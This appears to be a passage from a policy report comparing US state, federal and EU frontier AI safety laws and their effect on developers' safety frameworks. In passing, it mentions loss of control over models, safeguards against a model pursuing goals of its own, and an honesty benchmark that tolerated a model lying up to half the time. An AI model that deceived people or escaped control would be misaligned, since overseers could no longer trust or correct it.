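Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not expressly exclude foreign ones. Neither law gives Kenya a right to learn of an incident that affects Kenyans.

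### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, explains that the changes replaced much of the text with language from SB 53 and removed a test based on training costs of more than $100 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

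New York uses almost the same definition of an incident as California but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles registration more than licensing, because the developer identifies its owners and contact people but does not have to prove that its model is safe.

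Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The law's main addition is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". Large developers must begin these audits in 2028. They must also report critical incidents to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

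A compliance audit can show that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but it is less useful if the developer promised little. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by normally requiring outside evaluators to test the model itself.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
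| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Risks covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons help, autonomous crime or loss of control | Same as California | Closely follows California | Systemic risks, which under the Code include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
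| Outside audit | Not required, but the developer must disclose its use of outside evaluators | Same as California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | No firm duty in the Act; the Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

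California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company may worry more about bad publicity, or about an employee who can prove that it broke its own rules, than about the fine.

### A model that EU law covers and SB 53 does not

Suppose an American firm with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By the engineers' formula, the model could have 400 billion parameters and be trained on about 21 trillion tokens.

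The total is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. If the firm offers the model in France, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk normally apply. The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of this firm's revenue is $6 million, so its maximum is €15 million. SB 53 doesn't apply at all, because the firm is not a frontier developer under California's definition. If the firm sells only in the United States and Kenya, neither the EU nor any of the three states requires it to test for catastrophic risks.

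The firm might then improve the model through reinforcement learning that uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations. California counts this computation too, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the firm a frontier developer. It must now publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But its revenue is still below $500 million, so it does not need a safety framework. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act name only large developers, so it is unclear what the attorney general could do if the firm ignored its basic duties. If a company with $10 billion in revenue bought the firm, their combined revenue would make the firm a large developer.

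The high threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but California's officials, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below it. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

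### Enforcement of SB 53

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework was ambiguously worded and required these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

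The dispute shows a weakness in holding a company to a framework it wrote. A prosecutor would first have to prove what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI could rewrite the ambiguous passage for future models. Still, without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise.

The public will get a little more information in 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January as the due date for the first annual report on critical safety incidents. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures. Officials will combine and anonymise the information in both, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which companies were involved.

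### The campaign to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the ban.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. A state that needs the broadband money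 may still hesitate to pass a new law.

Trump's order criticised Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, which Colorado has since rewritten. Federal pressure may have contributed, but the governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it in August 2025, before the order. Colorado's experience is also an imperfect guide to the future of SB 53, because the Colorado act dealt with decisions such as those about jobs and loans, not catastrophic risk.

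Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft bill. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill limited to frontier AI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

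### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53's structure and language but would be stricter. It would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control over the model, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would need an annual compliance audit. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

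The bill would also define size differently, treating a developer as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The firm in the earlier example would easily meet the revenue condition. If it had also spent $1 billion and its model had crossed 10²⁶ operations, it would need a framework and an audit, although California would still treat it as a smaller developer. This test suits an industry in which companies can spend heavily on dangerous capabilities before they earn much.

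Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed independent verification organisation. It would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not just whether the company had followed its framework. The standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify a serious danger by predicting very large benefits.

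If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison. None of the three state laws provides for comparable emergency orders.

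In return, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force. States could still protect children, apply general laws to AI companies and regulate the businesses that use AI systems.

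The ban could cover more developers than the federal duties that replace the state laws. It applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's own duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. California could not require the firm with the 5 × 10²⁵ model to report safety incidents, even though the federal law would not require it either. The effect on state transparency rules is less clear, because that part of the ban covers only information related to "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. A state could argue that smaller models fall outside it.

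### The case for one national standard

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative as an emerging patchwork of state laws. During a serious incident, engineers trying to contain a model might also have to prepare separate reports for California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines.

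The better argument for federal law is that the federal government can do things states cannot. Federal officials can use classified intelligence to judge whether a model would help a foreign government build a weapon, and they can negotiate with China. A nationwide emergency order would avoid disputes over whether one state has the power to stop a model's release everywhere. A national law would also be written by legislators elected across the country. People in Texas use the same models as Californians but have no vote for the California legislature, which wrote SB 53, and people in Kenya cannot vote for either legislature.

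The patchwork of state laws is so far a weak reason for preemption. The three laws have nearly the same definitions, and a developer that reports within 72 hours and undergoes an annual audit would satisfy most of what they require. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if it is at least as strict. Congress could therefore reduce duplicate reporting without preempting the state laws. The case for preemption would become stronger if states began to require conflicting tests or safeguards, which is more likely as they pass more laws.

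### The case for state authority

State laws protect against federal inaction and policy reversals. Trump could not have revoked SB 53 as he revoked Biden's executive order. A president could not revoke an act of Congress either, but could appoint an under secretary who set weak requirements and rarely enforced them. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek penalties, but states could not set a higher standard if the federal one proved too low.

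In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made this objection to the June draft, saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The objection also applies to the July bill, which would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Without Congress, the government could therefore exempt more developers but not add smaller ones whose models had become dangerous.

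Timing is another problem. The bill gives developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits, but its ban on state laws has no delay. California might therefore be unable to enforce SB 53's framework duty for about a year before the federal duty took effect. Congress could fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties take effect.

States can also try out rules that Congress may later adopt. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, and the bill's annual compliance audit requirement is like the one Illinois passed two months earlier. Outside audits were already part of the debate over SB 1047, so Illinois may not have been the direct source. But the states had at least worked out definitions that developers knew and lawmakers from both parties could accept.

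### A federal floor

Floor preemption would combine parts of both cases. Congress would set a national minimum, and stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that month that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

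Much of SB 53 might not survive even this version, because the federal bill is stricter on audits, penalties and the definition of an incident. California could keep only the provisions that require more than the federal bill, or amend its law to go further. Courts would also have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, for example if it sets a shorter reporting deadline but defines an incident more narrowly.

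With a federal floor, developers would lose the certainty of a single rule, which was the main thing the bill offered them. In principle, a floor would be better for people abroad. The higher standard for testing or weight security, whether state or federal, would also improve the model that Kenyans use, and a lax administration in Washington could not cancel a stricter state's rule on its own.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a floor in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate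 if every member voted.

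## Have binding rules changed what developers do?

The EU's duties for new models have applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, so developers have had some time to respond. Evidence that a rule caused a safety practice and spread it abroad would be convincing if it met four conditions:

- The developer did not follow the practice before the rule.
- It began to do so after the rule.
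- It also follows the practice outside the regulated market.
- Nothing else explains the change, such as an earlier promise or a rival's example.

These conditions are hard to apply. The AI Act became law in August 2024, a year before its duties for models began, so a developer that expected those duties might have started complying early. A law can also stop a company from dropping a practice. In that case there is no visible change, and estimating the law's effect requires guessing what the company would have done without it.

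Researchers also lack a comparison group. The GDPR studies covered hundreds or thousands of websites, but only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and most of the American ones sell in both California and the EU. A developer can't limit a capability test or weight security to one country, so the condition about other markets adds little for these practices, and the main question is whether the law caused them at all.

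### Frameworks before and after the laws

Publishing a safety framework is the practice with the clearest record. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first voluntary frameworks to September 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks before governments met for an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

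At that summit sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the promises as guidance, and they carry no legal penalty.

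| Date | What happened | Was a framework legally required? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | No |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks in Seoul | No |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives; Meta and xAI publish their first versions | No |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin for new models; signatories of the Code need a framework | Yes, in practice, for signatories with models in the upper tier |
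| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 | From 1 January 2026, for large developers in California |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for both SB 53 and the Code | Yes |

Twelve of the twenty signatories eventually published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven that had not: Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). A later copy omits Nvidia from this list. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices.

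Companies that published something did not always fulfil their promise. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met all their commitments.

The number of companies with a public framework grew from one to twelve under voluntary promises and has not grown since the laws took effect. Twelve companies had one in December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. The laws had little chance to increase that number, because most large American developers already had a framework, smaller firms fall below California's thresholds, and the Code calls for a public summary only in some cases.

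### How much of the Code was already industry practice?

Frameworks existed before the Code of Practice, but they might have left out most of what the Code requires. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked this for the Code's third draft in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For each measure in the draft's sixteen safety and security commitments, they searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as frameworks and model cards, and copied out any relevant passages.

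For most of the measures in the Code's safety chapter, at least five companies had already written relevant passages. Those developers would not meet the condition that the practice was absent before the rule. Most of the chapter therefore cannot count as practices that the EU invented and then exported.

The result is weaker than it may sound. A passage could be relevant to a measure without meeting it, for example if a company wrote that it might use outside evaluators and the draft required it to. The researchers say their report does not indicate legal compliance. They also compared texts, and a company may not do what its documents describe. Some documents may already have reflected the Code, because its drafting began in 2024. If five companies out of more than a dozen had a precedent for a measure, more than half may have had none, and a law could still change a lot at those companies.

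### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI had no public framework until the Seoul deadline. Meta published its first in early February 2025, and xAI published a draft on 10 February, as the summit in France opened. Neither the EU nor California required one at the time. The companies may have been preparing for the coming EU duties, but the Seoul promise explains the date better. It also explains why companies in very different legal positions published at around the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 framework from the South Korean company Naver and 2025 frameworks from Amazon and the Emirati company G42.

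xAI's later revisions follow the legal calendar more closely. Zhu collected versions from August 2025, 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026. The EU's duties began in the month of the August version, SB 53 took effect two days after the December one, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers about a month after the June one. Companies revise these documents for many reasons, so the dates alone prove little.

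The framework's wording is better evidence. In December 2025, xAI's standard for releasing a model required it to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The June version replaced this with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that incorporate a margin of security. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and a developer would be unlikely to choose it without European law in mind. The old threshold was lax, but an outsider could have checked whether a model met it, whereas under the new criteria xAI judges what is acceptable. European rules thus seem to have changed xAI's framework, which people anywhere can read, without making this part of it stricter.

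Meta made larger additions. By Zhu's count, its 2026 revision adds 57 commitments, strengthens 13 old ones and weakens 11. One of the weakened commitments is Meta's promise not to release a high-risk model, which it may now release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta had refused to sign the Code, but SB 53 required it to publish and follow a framework, so the California law is the more likely cause of the longer text. Meta may also have written more about risk because its models became more capable. It has not said publicly how much either law influenced the revision.

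### What independent grades show

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has graded developers since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Fortune (2025) reported on the previous edition in December 2025. The first edition's results below come from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes press coverage and gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

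| Developer | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Signed the Code's safety chapter by August 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | No |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | No |
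| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | Yes |

Most of the improvement came before SB 53 took effect. Between the last two editions, four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. Signing the Code made no visible difference either. None of the four signatories with grades in both editions improved, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the whole Code, came last.

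The institute's experts did observe that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The experts criticised all of these companies except xAI for weakening or abandoning promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the results as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

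A company's grade can fall without the company becoming less careful. The latest edition added indicators for major incidents and military use, which could lower a grade even if testing stayed the same. For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not return the institute's survey. The index also gives credit for signing the Code, so it partly measures promises to follow rules. It was published too early to capture any effect of the Commission's enforcement powers or of the laws in New York and Illinois.

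SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, graded only the frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment made on each criterion would score 54%, so a stronger framework than any of the twelve was possible. The scores date from just before SB 53 took effect and give a baseline for later comparisons. The institute's grades for frameworks draw on SaferAI's criteria, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

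The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in October 2023, measures what companies disclose about their models. According to Zhu, it shows that transparency improved and then declined.

### Citing the AI Act

Some of the most widely quoted evidence for a Brussels effect on AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on how 2,973 companies worldwide govern their use of AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based".

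The 47% represents about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample. Only 13% of the sample, or about 386 companies, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53%, or about 205, cited the Act, and the 96 companies are 47% of that group. About 34 of the 96 (35%) are American.

The 47% also needs to be compared with the share of all companies in the sample that were based outside the EU. If that share were, hypothetically, 80%, companies in the EU would be more than four times as likely to cite the Act as those outside it (about 18% compared with about 4%).

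Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company's headquarters do not determine whether the Act applies. As the article later explains, the Act also binds many foreign companies, so those that cite it may be describing their own legal duties.

Most companies in the sample use AI, in sectors such as finance and health care, rather than develop foundation models. A bank can mention the Act in its annual report as a legal risk and change nothing else. Only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Thomson Reuters, describing the same project, reports that 72% conduct no impact assessment for AI. These figures cover the whole sample, and the companies that cite the Act do better on some basics, such as board oversight. But large companies with big legal departments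 are probably more likely to do both, so the Act may not have caused the difference. The foundation used public information, so it could not check whether companies follow their policies.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the data, argues that companies may find it too complex and risky to run a separate AI governance system for each market, but concedes that influence is not the same as impact.

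### Did the rules and the practices have a common origin?

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta explain the similarity between laws and company practice differently in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They compare six American state bills with the Code, the Seoul Commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them include risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework that is published in some form. Caroli and Mehta doubt that the EU exported this model. They argue that the rules and the companies' policies evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, among many of the same people.

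Some of the same people worked on AI rules in both the United States and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, campaigned for California's SB 1047 and then led the group that drafted the measures on reducing technical risk in the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few companies, and many of the same campaign groups, commented on drafts in both places. The first influential document on regulating frontier models was American. EU negotiators used the computing threshold in Biden's executive order as a benchmark when they set their own.

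The history of the state bills supports this account. Legislators repeatedly removed duties that went beyond what the industry accepted. SB 53 gained a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025, but the final text omitted it, and New York dropped a similar one. The remaining duties were close to what leading developers already did. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and cases, reproduces a passage of SB 53 in which California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. If legislators select duties because companies already perform them, we would expect law and practice to match even if the law changed nothing.

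The two explanations differ on when companies would publish a framework. Under the de facto Brussels effect, developers would have started writing frameworks because the EU required them, then shared them with everyone. If rules and practices evolved together, leading developers would have published first and legislators would have copied them.

| Developer | First public framework | Does the EU's duty explain it? | Later change that a law may explain |
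|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No, it came almost two years earlier | A separate compliance document for SB 53 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No | One document for SB 53 and the Code |
| Meta | February 2025 | Probably not; the Seoul deadline fits better | 57 new commitments in 2026 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Probably not, for the same reason | EU terms in the version of June 2026 |
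| Mistral | None by mid-2026 | There is nothing to explain | None visible |

The first publications fit CSIS's account much better. Mistral's case is especially hard to reconcile with the Brussels effect, because the EU has more power over Mistral than over any other developer in the table. The case isn't conclusive, since Mistral could have sent the AI Office a framework that outsiders have never seen.

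The later documents are different. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. OpenAI had no such document before the laws, cites them as its reason for writing it, and publishes the same text for readers in Kenya and France. This meets all four conditions, and Bradford's economic logic applies because one document costs less to maintain than two. California deserves at least as much credit as Brussels, because SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself.

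A new compliance document may describe practices a developer already followed. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years. Both companies have an interest in appearing careful before any law required it, but the dates of their earlier frameworks support their accounts.

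CSIS's argument is also incomplete, because it explains why the texts resemble each other better than it explains why companies wrote their first frameworks. In 2023 the EU was negotiating the AI Act and OpenAI was publicly calling for licences for powerful models. Some developers may have adopted policies partly to shape the coming laws or to make strict ones look unnecessary. If so, the prospect of regulation influenced them before any rule existed. No public evidence establishes how large this influence was, and a test based on the dates of laws cannot detect it.

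### Do the laws stop developers from weakening their frameworks?

Anthropic argues that SB 53 mandates safety practices that companies already had, which prevents them from quietly abandoning those practices when competition intensifies.

Zhu's study allows a rough test of whether developers change their commitments "quietly". It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and records whether each one became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or stayed the same. It then compares the changes with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was "silent" if a reader of that account would not learn that the specific commitment had changed in that direction.

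Eight of the revisions came with such an account. Of their 392 significant changes, 64% were silent. The figure falls to 30% if a change is not counted as silent when the company hinted at it, for example by naming the general topic. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions more open. The share of changes that were silent rose from 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect to 67% in the five afterwards, while the share that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, neither difference is good evidence of an effect. The law also requires companies to justify material changes but not to list them, so a company can comply and still leave readers to find the details. Zhu proposes requiring a list.

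xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The last came in June 2026, when SB 53 was in force. If xAI counts as a large developer and its changes were material under the law, it had to publish a justification, and Zhu found none.

All of these numbers warrant caution because Claude models, which Anthropic makes, helped Zhu code the changes and carried out the reliability checks. Nobody else independently coded the documents by hand. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it, but matched much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker.

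In one of the clearest cases of a company attributing a change to the law, Microsoft loosened a commitment. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog says that it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. The Code asks for an annual review, so Microsoft's earlier schedule had gone beyond the legal minimum.

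Anthropic's compliance framework makes a vaguer promise about security audits than its voluntary policy once did, but under SB 53 the company could pay a penalty for breaking it. The voluntary policy used to describe independent checks and tests by well-known experts in breaking into computer systems. Version 3.0, from February 2026, left this out. The framework says more generally that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

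### Testing, security and release decisions

People are safer only if developers test their models better, guard the weights more closely or hold back dangerous releases. Written promises are easy to compare, but they can be a poor guide to what a company does. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models before release. Zhu found that the 2025 version contains only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Yet the Future of Life Institute's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

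It is hard to say whether the laws have increased testing. The US government's pre-deployment testing is done under voluntary agreements, so it cannot count as an effect of binding rules, and the public may see little of the outside evaluations that the Code requires. The institute's experts found large gaps in testing at xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, and no procedure linking test results to release decisions.

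Even less is known about weight security. The institute did not try to grade it, because companies rarely disclose what they spend to protect their weights. Outsiders might not notice even if the AI Act had led a developer to double its security budget.

Two other duties are a clearer test because most developers were not already doing what they required. One is the AI Act's requirement that every provider publish a summary of its training data. In January 2026, months after the duty began for new models, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described the disclosures of several major companies as still vague. The AI Office was still pursuing the matter in August. A binding rule that the Commission could not yet enforce had thus changed less than the Seoul promise. The comparison is a little unfair because a detailed summary may expose a company to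 copyright lawsuits, while a safety framework mostly improves its reputation.

Incident reports are more encouraging. Before the Act, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no AI Office to report their 2026 incidents to. But they also disclosed some of these incidents publicly, so the law may have mostly changed whom they report to rather than whether they report.

Binding rules have had the least influence on decisions to hold back a model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its model Mythos to the public because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS points out that this decision was consistent with the Seoul Commitments, but that no authority could have compelled it and another company might have decided differently. The pauses in training later that year were voluntary too. An early version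 of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, but legislators removed that clause before the bill became law.

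## When do developers make a separate version for one country?

A developer that doesn't want to follow one country's rules everywhere can keep its model out of that country, release it there later, or change only the version used there. The cheapest option depends on the costs of compliance and of separate versions described earlier, but the options affect safety differently.

| Choice | What the regulated country gets | Safety practices it leaves untouched elsewhere |
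|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | No official access | All of them, because the developer need not test or retrain a model for a market it doesn't serve |
| Delay the release | The model, once it meets the law's conditions | All of them until the later release; a fix to the weights can then benefit everyone |
| Change it locally | The same weights with a local filter, notice or age check | Training, capability tests and weight security, which all versions share |

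### Italy's halt of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Ten days before the order, a data breach had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and lacked a sufficient legal basis for training on it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

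The AI Act was still a draft at the time, so the Garante relied on the GDPR, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Developers of foundation models process personal data when they train on web pages about real people or store what users type. Their models can also produce false statements about people. Data protection law can therefore apply to a model in a country with no AI law, but it gives regulators little basis for asking whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

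The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the order that followed, set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to give people tools to object to the use of their data for training and to have false information about them corrected or erased. It had to offer these tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so it could have limited them to that country. The order required an age check only for users connecting from Italy.

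OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. In a statement reported by ANSA (2023), the Garante said OpenAI had given additional information to Europeans and, in some cases, to people outside Europe. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes most of the individual changes.

| OpenAI's change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| A setting that turns off chat history and keeps new conversations out of training | Worldwide |
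| A web page explaining how OpenAI trains on personal data | Worldwide, since anyone could read it |
| A form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | Europe, and possibly elsewhere |
| A way to have inaccurate personal information erased | Europe |
| A welcome screen with links to the new privacy policy | Italy |
| A request to confirm the user's age | Italy |

Accounts differ on who could use the objection form. Privacy Laws & Business reports that everyone had the right to object, but an Associated Press story in The Hill, *OpenAI* (2023), describes the form as for EU users. Lewis Silkin, a British law firm, found that the link worked but could not tell what happened after someone opted out.

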